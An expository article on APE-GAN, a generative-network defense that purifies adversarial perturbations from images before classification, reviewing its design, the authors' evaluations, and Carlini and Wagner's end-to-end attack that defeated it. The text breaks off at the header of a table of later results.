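# APE-GAN: removing adversarial perturbations with a generative network, and the attack that defeated it

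## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how does APE-GAN try to remove it?

APE-GAN (adversarial perturbation elimination with a generative adversarial network) is a defense for image classifiers. It passes each image through a neural network that tries to undo any tampering before the image reaches the classifier. Shen, Jin and colleagues presented the method in *APE-GAN* in July 2017 and reported that it sharply reduced the classifier's errors under several known attacks. That November, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner attacked the added network and the classifier as a single system, with a success rate of 100%.

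Researchers now call this kind of defense purification. A component called the purifier processes every input and passes the result to the target classifier, which labels it.

### Adversarial examples and their size

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible label. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier outputs the most probable label. At the end of 2013, Christian Szegedy and coworkers pointed out that a very small, carefully chosen change to an image can change this label. An image slightly altered on purpose so that the classifier mislabels it is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do.

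How small is small? Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give an extreme case: they made a well-known ImageNet classifier mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no human viewer could notice. To compare attacks in general one needs a number for the size of the perturbation, its distortion, and three measures are in common use. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), they are:

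- L0, the number of pixels that differ between the two images;
- L2, the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes;
- L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel.

The three norms can give very different values for the same change. In a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, turning one pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1 under all three norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 instead gives an L0 distortion of 784, an L2 distortion of 8.4 and an L-infinity distortion of 0.3. A distortion figure therefore means little unless the norm is stated. Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

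### The fast gradient sign method

APE-GAN learns from adversarial examples of one particular kind, which come from the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it. Write X for the clean image, y for its true label, and J(X, y) for the cost, the number that training made small and that is large when the classifier is wrong. The adversarial image is

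X′ = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y))

The gradient ∇J has one entry per pixel, and the entry's sign shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the cost. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the cost. For example, with ε = 0.1, a pixel of value 0.50 whose gradient entry is −0.002 moves to 0.40. It would also move to 0.40 if the entry were −2, because FGSM uses only the sign. A pixel near white could end up above 1, and CleverHans, the software library Shen and colleagues took their FGSM code from, has an option to clip such values back into the valid range, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

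Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a crude step works because neural networks behave almost linearly. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. If each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by ε · m · n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score shifts by almost 4. Random noise of the same strength shifts the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel.

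In their tests on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, a simple softmax classifier had an error rate of 99.9% with an ε of 0.25. That is a large change to a pixel, but MNIST pixels record little more than whether ink is present, and people can still read the digits easily. For a photograph in the ImageNet collection, a step of 0.007 changed a large network's classification.

FGSM takes a single step and is designed for speed, so it doesn't search for the smallest perturbation that works. Iterative attacks do search for it, including Carlini and Wagner's, which later defeated APE-GAN. Their perturbations can look quite different from a uniform shift of every pixel.

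### What the attacker knows

Whether an attack succeeds against a defended system also depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. The paper tests detectors of adversarial examples, but the levels apply directly to purifiers too. A classifier-only attacker computes the perturbation against the target classifier as if there were no purifier. A grey-box attacker knows that the purifier is there and how it was trained, but does not have its parameters. A white-box attacker has all the parameters of both the purifier and the classifier, and can compute gradients through both.

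They call these zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge. They regard the attacker who knows only the classifier as the weakest, one that any defense should easily withstand. A defense that fails against this attacker will also fail against the others, but withstanding it is little evidence that the defense can stop an attacker who knows more.

### Two networks in competition

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G produces images. The discriminator D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real data and not the generator's work. In the original version, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the generator's input is a vector z of random noise, and the two networks play for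 the value

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image and E stands for the average. Updates to the discriminator push the value up, which means scores near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones. Updates to the generator push it down, toward images that the discriminator scores as real.

The argument for APE-GAN relies on a theorem from the same paper. Let p_data be the probability distribution of real images and p_g that of generated ones. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)) for an image x. With this discriminator, the value of the formula reaches its minimum, −log 4, only when p_g equals p_data. The discriminator then returns one half for every image, because real and generated images have the same distribution.

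APE-GAN also reuses a practical trick from the original GAN. Early in training, the generated images are poor and the discriminator classifies them as fake with high confidence, so log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and the generator gets almost no gradient. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues therefore have the generator minimize −log D(G(z)), which has the same solution but gives much stronger gradients at this stage.

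### The design of APE-GAN

Shen and colleagues kept the two networks but gave the generator an image instead of noise. Their precedent was SRGAN, a network for enlarging low-resolution pictures, which Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) described in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*. SRGAN's generator turns a small, coarse picture into a large, detailed one, whereas APE-GAN's takes a perturbed picture and returns one of the same size, ideally without the perturbation.

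APE-GAN trains on pairs of images, a clean image X and its FGSM version X′. The generator turns X′ into a reconstruction G(X′), which should match X pixel by pixel. X also serves as an example of real data for the discriminator. After training, APE-GAN no longer needs the discriminator. It passes every incoming image, perturbed or not, through G and then to the unmodified target classifier.

Shen and colleagues consider it an advantage that this training requires no knowledge of the target classifier's architecture or parameters. This is correct, but the training does require some classifier, because FGSM needs a gradient to produce the training images. That classifier can be different from the one the purifier will protect.

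The generator for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 (a collection of small color photographs in ten classes) has only four layers:

1. a convolution with 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels;
2. a convolution with 128 filters of 3 by 3;
3. a deconvolution, or transposed convolution, with 64 output channels;
4. a deconvolution with as many output channels as the image has, one for grey and three for color.

Each convolution has a stride of 2, so it halves the height and width, and each deconvolution doubles them. A 28 by 28 MNIST digit shrinks to 14 by 14 and then 7 by 7, and a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 picture shrinks to 8 by 8, before each returns to its original size. Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to keep training stable, and a leaky ReLU, a simple nonlinear function, follow each of the first three layers. A sigmoid after the last layer keeps the output pixels between 0 and 1.

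The network's middle layer is narrow, but it holds more numbers than the input image. For a digit, it has 7 by 7 positions with 128 channels, which makes 6,272 numbers, eight times the number of pixels. The middle layer is also larger than the input for CIFAR-10. The network's shape therefore doesn't force it to discard anything, including the perturbation, so what it removes depends on its training.

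The discriminator for these two datasets has three stride-2 convolutions, with 64, 128 and 256 filters, followed by one fully connected layer with a sigmoid that gives the score. For ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, both networks are deeper. The generator has three convolutions and three deconvolutions, and the discriminator has four convolutions and two fully connected layers.

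### The losses

The generator minimizes a weighted sum:

generator loss = 0.7 × squared error + 0.3 × adversarial loss

The squared error is (X − G(X′))² averaged over all pixels. The adversarial loss for each image is 1 − log D(G(X′)), which is small when the discriminator classifies the reconstruction as a clean image. The constant 1 has no effect on training, and without it the loss is the −log D form that SRGAN also uses.

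The squared-error term keeps each reconstruction close to its own original. But when several clean images are plausible, the output with the lowest squared error is their average, and Ledig and colleagues point out that such averages look too smooth. They addressed this with the adversarial term, which rewards outputs that lie on the manifold of natural images, the thin region of pixel space where realistic pictures are.

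The adversarial term is larger than the squared error, even though its weight is 0.3 and the squared error's is 0.7. If an MNIST generator returned its input unchanged, with every pixel off by 0.3, the squared error would be 0.09, or 0.063 after weighting. On CIFAR-10, where Shen and colleagues used an ε of 0.1, the weighted error would be 0.007. A discriminator that returned one half would contribute about 0.21 through the −log D part. The size of a loss term is not the same as its effect on the network's parameters, but the adversarial term is clearly more than a minor addition here. In SRGAN, its weight was one thousandth of the content term's.

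The discriminator's loss has a problem in the paper as printed. It reads

−Σ [log D(X) + log D(G(X′))]

Both terms shrink as D rises, so this formula rewards high scores for clean images and for reconstructions alike. A discriminator that returned 1 for everything would reach the minimum, zero, without telling anything apart. The standard form is

−Σ [log D(X) + log(1 − D(G(X′)))]

which rewards high scores on clean images and low scores on reconstructions.

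The printed loss is most likely a slip. Shen and colleagues describe the discriminator as a network that separates clean images from reconstructed ones, and the min-max objective they print earlier has a minus sign before the second term, so there the discriminator is at least trained to lower D(G(X′)). Their training schedule also fits the standard loss better. They update the generator twice per iteration because the discriminator otherwise learns too fast and its loss falls to zero. Extra generator updates counteract this under the standard loss but would speed it up under the printed one, because both networks would then be raising D(G(X′)).

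Training with the formula as printed would push the discriminator's output toward 1 for every input, so the adversarial term would give the generator almost no gradient. The generator would then be an ordinary denoising network trained with a squared-error loss. Carlini and Wagner's attack does not depend on the printed formula, because they used the implementation that Shen and colleagues released.

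### Training settings

Shen and colleagues trained a separate generator for each dataset, each time with FGSM images at a single value of ε.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input size | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, color | 256 × 256, color |
| Training images | full training set | full training set | 50,000 at random |
| FGSM step ε | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8/255 (about 0.03) |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 10 | 30 |
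| Batch size | 64 | 64 | 16 |

The optimizer was Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with an initial learning rate of 0.0002. The MNIST run was very short, with two passes over 60,000 training digits in batches of 64, or fewer than 1,900 iterations. For ImageNet, a resizing step fitted the generator's output to the target classifiers, which take images of 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels.

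### Why should this remove perturbations?

Shen and colleagues reason that an adversarial image differs from its original by a small perturbation, so removing the perturbation would make the distribution of processed images match that of clean images. A GAN is at its optimum exactly when the generator's distribution equals the data distribution. They conclude that convergence to that optimum "coincides with the demand of the elimination of adversarial perturbations".

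This argument is partly right. A generator that restored every training image perfectly would have zero squared error, and its outputs would have the clean distribution, so the two terms of the loss do not conflict at the ideal point. But matching the clean distribution does not guarantee that each image is restored correctly. If 3s and 7s were equally common, a generator that turned every perturbed 3 into a clean 7 and every perturbed 7 into a clean 3 could still match the distribution of clean digits, and the classifier would get all of them wrong. The squared error term, not the GAN theorem, rules out such swaps.

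The theorem also describes an ideal game, in which the generator and discriminator can be any functions. Real networks have a fixed number of parameters, and Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues concede that theoretical guarantees are lacking for such networks. They are still lacking. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that with neural networks the game is nonconvex for one player and nonconcave for the other, so the classical conditions for global convergence don't hold.

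Even if training reached the ideal point, the guarantee would cover only FGSM images. "The generator's distribution" means the distribution of G(X′) when X′ is an FGSM image from the training procedure, and the squared error is also computed only over FGSM images. Suppose a function H agrees with a perfect generator G on every FGSM image but returns meaningless output on every other input. G and H have exactly the same loss, so minimizing the loss implies nothing about inputs that FGSM did not produce.

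The printed objective trains APE-GAN's generator only on FGSM images, which are a tiny fraction of the perturbed images an attacker could use. For a given classifier and ε, FGSM produces one perturbed image per clean image. But the images within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 from a single MNIST digit form a box with 2^784 corners, and an attacker may choose any point in it. The objective also leaves out unperturbed images, although Carlini and Wagner describe the generator as a network trained to handle normal images too.

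A trained generator may still work on other inputs. A real network is a continuous function with limited freedom, so it can't behave like H right next to its training images, and what it learned from FGSM may well carry over to other kinds of perturbation. How far it carries over has to be measured for each attack. Later work on defenses has addressed this gap directly. For instance, *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples* adds a term to the training objective to correct the bias between attack types used in training and those that were not.

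APE-GAN trains its generator on images made with FGSM, which computes perturbations from a classifier's gradient without using the generator. The training data therefore contain no perturbations designed to get past the generator, but a white-box attacker can produce them.

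## What did the authors' tests show, and which attacker did they assume?

Shen and colleagues tested APE-GAN against seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to see how well training on FGSM images generalizes. The error rate fell sharply for all seven. But they computed every perturbation against the classifier alone, so the results apply to an attacker who ignores the generator.

### The attacks and the classifiers

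They used the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a random sample of 10,000 images for ImageNet. Besides FGSM, they ran these attacks:

- L-BFGS, the optimization attack from Szegedy and coworkers' original work, which searches for a small L2 perturbation that produces a wrong label;
- DeepFool, which treats the classifier as if it were linear, steps toward the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes;
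- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes a few pixels, choosing at each step those that most favor the wrong label;
- Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W for short) in three versions, one each for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms.

Where possible, Shen and colleagues took the target classifiers from the attacks' authors or from software libraries, so the classifier and its error rate on clean images change from row to row in their results. They tested FGSM on CIFAR-10 against DenseNet40, which misclassifies 9.9% of clean images, but tested C&W on the same dataset against a weaker network that misclassifies 20.2%.

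The table groups attacks by norm and gives error rates in percent, before and after purification. The last row is for the classifiers used with FGSM.

| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | 96.3 → 2.8 | 77.8 → 26.4 | 72.9 → 40.1 |
| C&W | L-infinity | 100 → 1.2 | 100 → 32.2 | 100 → 27.0 |
| C&W | L2 | 100 → 1.5 | 100 → 30.5 | 99.7 → 26.1 |
| L-BFGS | L2 | 93.4 → 2.2 | 92.7 → 19.9 | 93.3 → 42.9 |
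| DeepFool | L2 | 97.1 → 2.2 | 98.3 → 19.2 | 98.4 → 45.9 |
| C&W | L0 | 100 → 27.0 | 100 → 46.9 | 100 → 29.4 |
| JSMA | L0 | 97.8 → 38.6 | 94.1 → 38.3 | 98.7 → 45.0 |
| None (clean images) | – | 0.8 → 1.2 | 9.9 → 10.3 | 22.9 → 24.0 |

On MNIST, purification leaves the error rate below 3% for five of the seven attacks. The CIFAR-10 error rates are harder to compare because the attacks were tested on different classifiers. After purification, C&W L2 raises its classifier's error rate by about 10 points, from 20.2% to 30.5%, while FGSM raises its classifier's by about 16 points, to 26.4%. The gap between the two attacks is clear on ImageNet. If the C&W row used the Inception v3 network, as Carlini and Wagner's own tests did, purified C&W images were almost as easy to classify as purified clean ones.

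Surprisingly, the generator does worse on FGSM, the one attack it trained on, than on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is generally considered much stronger. Much of the difference is probably due to the size of the perturbations, because Carlini and Wagner's are smaller and leave less to remove. FGSM's L2 distortion is about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 0.1, and about 16 on an Inception-sized photograph with ε = 8/255. Carlini and Wagner report average L2 distortions of 0.33 and 0.96 for their attack on their own CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, also found that one-step FGSM images survived transformations such as blur, noise and JPEG compression better than images from the iterative attacks they tried.

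On the two small datasets, the generator does worst against JSMA and C&W L0, the attacks that change few pixels. On MNIST, C&W L0 needs to change only 16 pixels on average in Carlini and Wagner's tests, and JSMA sets each pixel it picks to full black or full white. In the FGSM images used for training, by contrast, all pixels move by the same moderate amount. A generator that has learned to remove a faint overall pattern may well leave in an isolated white dot as if it were part of the digit.

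Shen and colleagues report that JSMA raised the error on ImageNet to 98.7%, which is puzzling because Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on that dataset. Its search over pairs of pixels would take about 2^36 operations per step, and without that search its success rate collapsed. The two groups must have run the attack differently.

### Clean images and stronger steps

In the printed objective, clean images serve as targets but never as inputs to the generator, so it could have damaged them badly. It did not. Purification cost 0.4 percentage points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on ImageNet. On images with random Gaussian noise it even helped slightly, for example lowering the CIFAR-10 error from 11.3% to 10.7%. (Shen and colleagues give the noise a variance of 0.05, which would be very heavy for a color photograph. DenseNet40 lost so little accuracy that 0.05 may really be the standard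 deviation.)

They also varied the strength of FGSM while keeping the generator fixed. They had trained the generator with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

| FGSM step ε | MNIST error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.9 → 0.8 | 77.8 → 26.4 |
| 0.2 | 86.0 → 1.1 | 84.7 → 45.2 |
| 0.3 | 96.3 → 2.8 | 86.3 → 55.9 |
| 0.4 | 98.0 → 21.0 | 87.2 → 63.4 |

The MNIST generator handled perturbations weaker than those it was trained on, but the error jumped from 2.8% to 21.0% just above the training strength. On CIFAR-10, the error rose with every increase in ε beyond 0.1. A defense shouldn't be expected to hold at the largest values, since a shift of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey. But even doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 added almost 19 points to the error with the generator in place, while barely raising it without the generator. An attacker who knows nothing about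 the generator can therefore gain a good deal by using stronger perturbations.

### Iterative attacks and adversarial training

The main alternative at the time was adversarial training, which adds adversarial images with their correct labels to the classifier's training data. Shen and colleagues compared the two approaches in experiments where they called their method AE-GAN and used somewhat different training settings. The attack was an iterative form of FGSM that takes several steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

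| Steps | Dataset | No defense, error (%) | Adversarial training, error (%) | AE-GAN, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MNIST | 24.8 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | MNIST | 70.7 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | MNIST | 75.9 | 20.2 | 16.0 |
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 39.4 | 39.0 |
| 2 | CIFAR-10 | 68.6 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| 5 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

The second step almost triples the undefended MNIST classifier's error but barely changes the purified one's. By the fifth step, AE-GAN's error has reached 16%. On CIFAR-10 the two defenses are nearly tied, but the purifier took 951 seconds to train there, while the adversarially trained model took 2,675 because it had to learn from a growing set of attack images.

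For this comparison, Shen and colleagues computed the attack images on a separate network and then showed them to the classifier under test. Such an attack relies on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one network to fool another as well. The attacker used neither the gradients of the classifier under test nor those of the purifier. The results therefore don't show how adversarial training and purification compare when someone attacks each of them directly.

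Another experiment tested whether a generator trained on one dataset works on another. When a generator trained on CIFAR-10 processed photographs of traffic signs, the classifier's error under the one-step attack fell only from 45.5% to 42.6%. A generator trained on the signs reduced it to 33.3%. The generator therefore seems to depend on the kind of picture it was trained on, even though it handles unfamiliar attacks well.

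### A "white-box" attacker who ignores the purifier

Shen and colleagues state that resisting white-box attacks is the core of their work, and they leave black-box attacks aside. They define a white-box attacker as one with "complete access to the target model", including its architecture and all its parameters. The target model is the classifier without the generator, and the attacks never used the generator's gradients. Each cell of the main table has two numbers for the same set of adversarial images, the first from when the classifier labeled them directly and the second from when it labeled them after purification.

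In the usual terms, then, these are classifier-only attacks and not white-box ones.

The label matters because other researchers used it differently. Two months earlier, Meng and Chen (2017) had proposed a similar defense in *MagNet*, with an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) as the purifier. They also assumed an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, but they called the attack black-box if the attacker lacked the defense's parameters. A reader comparing the two papers could easily conclude that APE-GAN had passed a harder test than MagNet, when the attackers were much the same.

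Meng and Chen also explain that the stricter setting is so hard because a purifier followed by a classifier is itself a classifier. An attacker who has all its parameters can use the same method that worked on the original classifier, and there is no reason to think the new one lacks adversarial examples. They found that MagNet became less accurate in this setting. The same argument applies to APE-GAN, since its generator is an ordinary differentiable network.

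Shen and colleagues' choice of attacker can be defended, because an attacker may well have a copy of a public classifier and not know that someone has put a purifier in front of it. The tests are relevant to that situation, but they are not evidence of white-box robustness, which most readers would take to cover the whole defended system.

### Why confidence-zero examples are easy to undo

Even for a classifier-only attack, the C&W L2 test was a mild one. The attack has a confidence parameter, κ, and Shen and colleagues set it to zero. Let the lead of the attacker's chosen label be its logit minus the highest logit among the other labels. The attack then minimizes

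‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(−lead(x′), −κ)

where x is the clean image, x′ the adversarial one, ‖x′ − x‖ the L2 distortion and c a constant that the attack finds by search. The first term pulls x′ back toward the clean image. The second rewards a larger lead, but only up to κ, so the search settles where the lead is about κ. With κ = 0 the wrong label is practically tied with the runner-up, and x′ sits just past the decision boundary.

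A little algebra shows how fragile this is. Carlini and Wagner found that the chosen label's logit changes almost linearly along the line from the clean image to the adversarial one. Suppose the lead does too, and that on the clean image the chosen label trails by g. The attack has to raise the lead by g + κ in total. A purifier that removes a fraction α of the perturbation takes back α(g + κ), and the attack fails if this is more than κ, which means

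α > κ / (g + κ)

With κ = 0, removing any part of the perturbation is enough. With κ = 20 and g = 10, the purifier has to remove more than two thirds of it. The higher κ also requires more distortion, three times as much in this example. A real purifier also adds its own changes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Shen and colleagues' own procedure hints at this fragility. They stored adversarial images as floating-point numbers because rounding pixels to the usual 256 levels seriously degraded the images, even though it moves a pixel by at most about 0.002. Carlini and Wagner had met the same problem and used a further search to repair their images after rounding.

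Even a plain 3 by 3 blur does fairly well on this test. When Carlini and Wagner applied one to low-confidence C&W images of digits, 80% were no longer misclassified. APE-GAN does better, with an error of 1.5% on MNIST. High-confidence images needed three times the distortion to stay misclassified after the blur, but when Carlini and Wagner included the blur in the attack, the distortion they needed did not rise. A transformation can therefore remove most confidence-zero perturbations and still offer no protection against an attacker who knows about it.

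Raising κ also helps an attacker who knows nothing of the defense. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half the data, and found that the share of adversarial images that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100% at κ = 20. *TREND* (2020) confirms that confidence-zero C&W images transfer poorly and finds that DeepFool images do too, because both attacks stop at low-confidence images tailored to one network. This casts some doubt on the DeepFool row of the main table too.

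The closest evidence on a purifier comes from *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which attacked MagNet's classifier at many values of κ without using any knowledge of the defense. On MNIST, the purifier's effect faded between κ = 10 and κ = 20. MagNet still stopped at least 90% of the C&W images because its detector, which rejects inputs far from normal images, caught more of them as κ grew. APE-GAN has no detector. On CIFAR-10, 52% of C&W images got past MagNet at κ = 20. When the attack also penalized the sum of absolute pixel changes, about 90% of images got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. A test at κ = 0 doesn't show whether APE-GAN would have done better or worse than MagNet against these attacks.

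Shen and colleagues knew what the parameter κ does, since they write that increasing it makes adversarial examples more powerful. Carlini and Wagner had also urged defenders, in their original paper, to test with high-confidence examples.

The tests show that the generator generalizes. It was trained only on one-step perturbations of a single strength, yet it undid most of the damage from several quite different attacks. One generator per dataset worked with several target classifiers, so it was not merely reversing the quirks of the network used to produce its training images. This makes it useful against adversarial images made for an undefended copy of a classifier, with a small loss of accuracy. Shen and colleagues invited attacks and released their code, so others could check whether the generator held up against an attacker who had it too. Carlini and Wagner then used that code to break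 the defense.

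## How did Carlini and Wagner defeat it?

Carlini and Wagner were mainly interested in MagNet, which the same paper also breaks. They write that they "did not set out to bypass" APE-GAN and included it because its design is so similar to MagNet's. They took the L2 attack that Shen and colleagues had already tested and computed it on the generator and the classifier together. The attack succeeded on every image, whereas computing it on the classifier alone had left an error rate of only 1.5% on purified MNIST digits.

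### One change to the loss

With t for the attacker's chosen label and Zᵢ(x′) for the logit of label i, the attack at confidence zero solves

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

with the loss

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), 0 )

The loss is how far label t's score falls below the highest score among the other labels, or zero if t scores highest. The attack uses binary search to look for the smallest c that still works, because a larger c would add unnecessary distortion. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack sets x′ = ½(tanh(ω) + 1) and adjusts ω, which can take any value.

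For APE-GAN, Carlini and Wagner replaced Z(x′) with Z(G(x′)):

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(G(x′)) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(G(x′)), 0 )

Carlini and Wagner left the rest of the attack unchanged. The distortion term still compares x′ with x, so it penalizes only changes to the submitted image, and the purified image G(x′) can be any distance from the original. The classifier's label for x′ itself no longer matters, because the attack only requires the classifier to assign label t to G(x′).

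Although confidence zero made for such a mild test before, it is enough here because the loss includes G, so the attack accounts for every step between the image it optimizes and the label.

### Why gradients pass through the generator

To run gradient descent on the new loss, the attacker needs its derivative with respect to every pixel of x′. The chain rule gives

∇ℓ(x′) = J(x′)ᵀ · v

Here v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the purified image, and J(x′) is the matrix of derivatives of each output pixel of G with respect to each input pixel. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes this product layer by layer.

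Every layer of Shen and colleagues' generator lets the gradient through. The convolutions and deconvolutions are linear, and batch normalization, in its usual form after training, is a fixed scaling and shift. A leaky ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and a small positive slope for negative ones, so it never blocks the gradient completely. The final sigmoid is the most likely obstacle. Its slope at an output value s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.01 for a nearly black pixel with value 0.01. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are nearly black or nearly white, so the gradient may well be faint there, though it was evidently strong enough for the attack to work.

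The generator also has no random or rounding step that would make its derivatives useless, because Shen and colleagues had to send gradients back through its layers to train it.

### How much distortion did the attack need?

Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on the first 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Shen and colleagues' code. For each image, they chose a random incorrect label as the target. They did not test the ImageNet version.

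| Dataset | Success rate, with or without APE-GAN | Mean L2 distortion, classifier alone | Mean L2 distortion, with APE-GAN | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

A success rate of 100% would not by itself discredit a defense, because this attack has no distortion limit. With enough distortion, an attacker could turn a picture of a 3 into a clear picture of a 7, which even an ideal classifier would label 7. A purifier can, however, raise the distortion that the attacker needs, ideally until the image has visibly changed.

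APE-GAN did not come close to that. A distortion of 0.72, spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by 0.013, or about 3 of the usual 256 levels. The FGSM images that the generator learned to clean had a distortion of about 5.5, more than seven times as much. The generator could remove large perturbations of the kind it was trained on, but not a much smaller one computed with knowledge of the generator. An attacker who accepted any wrong label would probably need even smaller distortions than these, since the random targets include labels that are hard to reach.

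Carlini and Wagner conclude that all three defenses they studied increase robustness by about the same amount, roughly 30%. That is close to the average of the six increases in their results, about a third, but it doesn't match APE-GAN's increase on either dataset, which was 6% on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST increase is negligible, but the CIFAR-10 increase is harder to dismiss, and their statement that APE-GAN "does not significantly increase robustness" seems a little hasty for that dataset.

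There are still reasons not to make much of the 67% rise. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers in the same paper needed mean distortions between 0.30 and 0.56, so the choice of classifier, perhaps together with the search settings, made about as much difference as adding APE-GAN did. An attack also gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial image. If the search works less well through the generator, some of the rise is due to a less effective search rather than greater robustness.

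### Were the reconstructions worse than the attack images?

Carlini and Wagner also tried to find out why the generator failed. They measured a mean distance from the original images of 4.3 for the adversarial images and 5.8 for the generator's reconstructions, so the reconstructions were about a third farther away. In their example images, faint lines in the adversarial images become more pronounced after reconstruction. They conclude that the attack caused the generator itself to produce worse reconstructions.

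They don't say which dataset or norm they used for these two averages, or explain why the averages are so much larger than the distortions in their table of results. A different pixel scale is one possible explanation. If pixels ran from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, every L2 distance would double, and the MNIST figure of 2.17 would become 4.34. This is only a guess, but the comparison between 4.3 and 5.8 holds on any scale as long as both use the same one.

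More seriously, the paper doesn't report how far the generator moves clean images. The generator presumably changes them a little too, so part of the 5.8 may be ordinary reconstruction error unrelated to the attack. The wrong labels prove that the perturbation survived purification in some form, but it is less certain how much the generator amplified it.

Amplification would not be surprising, though. Training penalized reconstructions far from the original, but only on FGSM images, and no term in the attack's loss keeps G(x′) near x.

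### An example in two dimensions

A constructed example with two "pixels" shows how a purifier can restore every image from one attack perfectly and still fail against another. Let the clean point be (1, 0), and let the classifier compute the score x₁ + 2x₂, where a positive score means the correct label. The purifier is

G(x) = (x₁ − 0.5x₂, 0)

It leaves the clean point where it is.

An attacker who considers only the classifier lowers the score fastest by moving in the direction (−1, −2). This path reaches the decision boundary at (0.8, −0.4), a distance of 0.447 from the clean point. Slightly farther along, at (0.75, −0.5), the score is −0.25 and the classifier is wrong. But G maps this point to (0.75 + 0.25, 0) = (1, 0), the clean point. G maps every point on the path back to (1, 0), so going farther would not help the attacker.

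An end-to-end attacker uses the score after purification, x₁ − 0.5x₂. The best direction is now (−1, 0.5), which reaches the boundary at (0.2, 0.4). Any further step that way gives the wrong label.

| Point | Distance from (1, 0) | Score without G | Purified point | Score with G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Classifier-only attack: (0.75, −0.5) | 0.559 | −0.25 | (1, 0) | 1 |
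| End-to-end attack: (0.2, 0.4) | 0.894 | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The classifier alone labels (0.2, 0.4) correctly, with the same score as the clean point. It makes a mistake only after the purifier moves the point. The purified point, (0, 0), is at distance 1 from the clean point, farther than the attack point is. Carlini and Wagner reported the same pattern for APE-GAN.

The purifier in this example helps, doubling the distance to the boundary from 0.447 to 0.894, but a test with the classifier-only attack would make it look unbeatable. The numbers are chosen to make the two attack directions perpendicular, so the restoration is exact. A trained generator is nonlinear and much messier, and APE-GAN raised the required distortion by less than this toy purifier does.

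### Later end-to-end tests of APE-GAN

Carlini and Wagner's short experiment did not test APE-GAN under a fixed distortion limit. Kang, Tran and colleagues (2021) ran that test on CIFAR-10 in *CAP-GAN*, while evaluating their own purifier. They reimplemented APE-GAN and the other defenses in one codebase and let attacks change each color value by at most 8 of 256 levels. Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small FGSM-like steps and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. They also used MI-FGSM, an iterative FGSM that carries momentum from one step to the next.

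The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | No defense | APE-GAN, classifier-only attack | APE-GAN, end-to-end attack |
|---|---|---|---|
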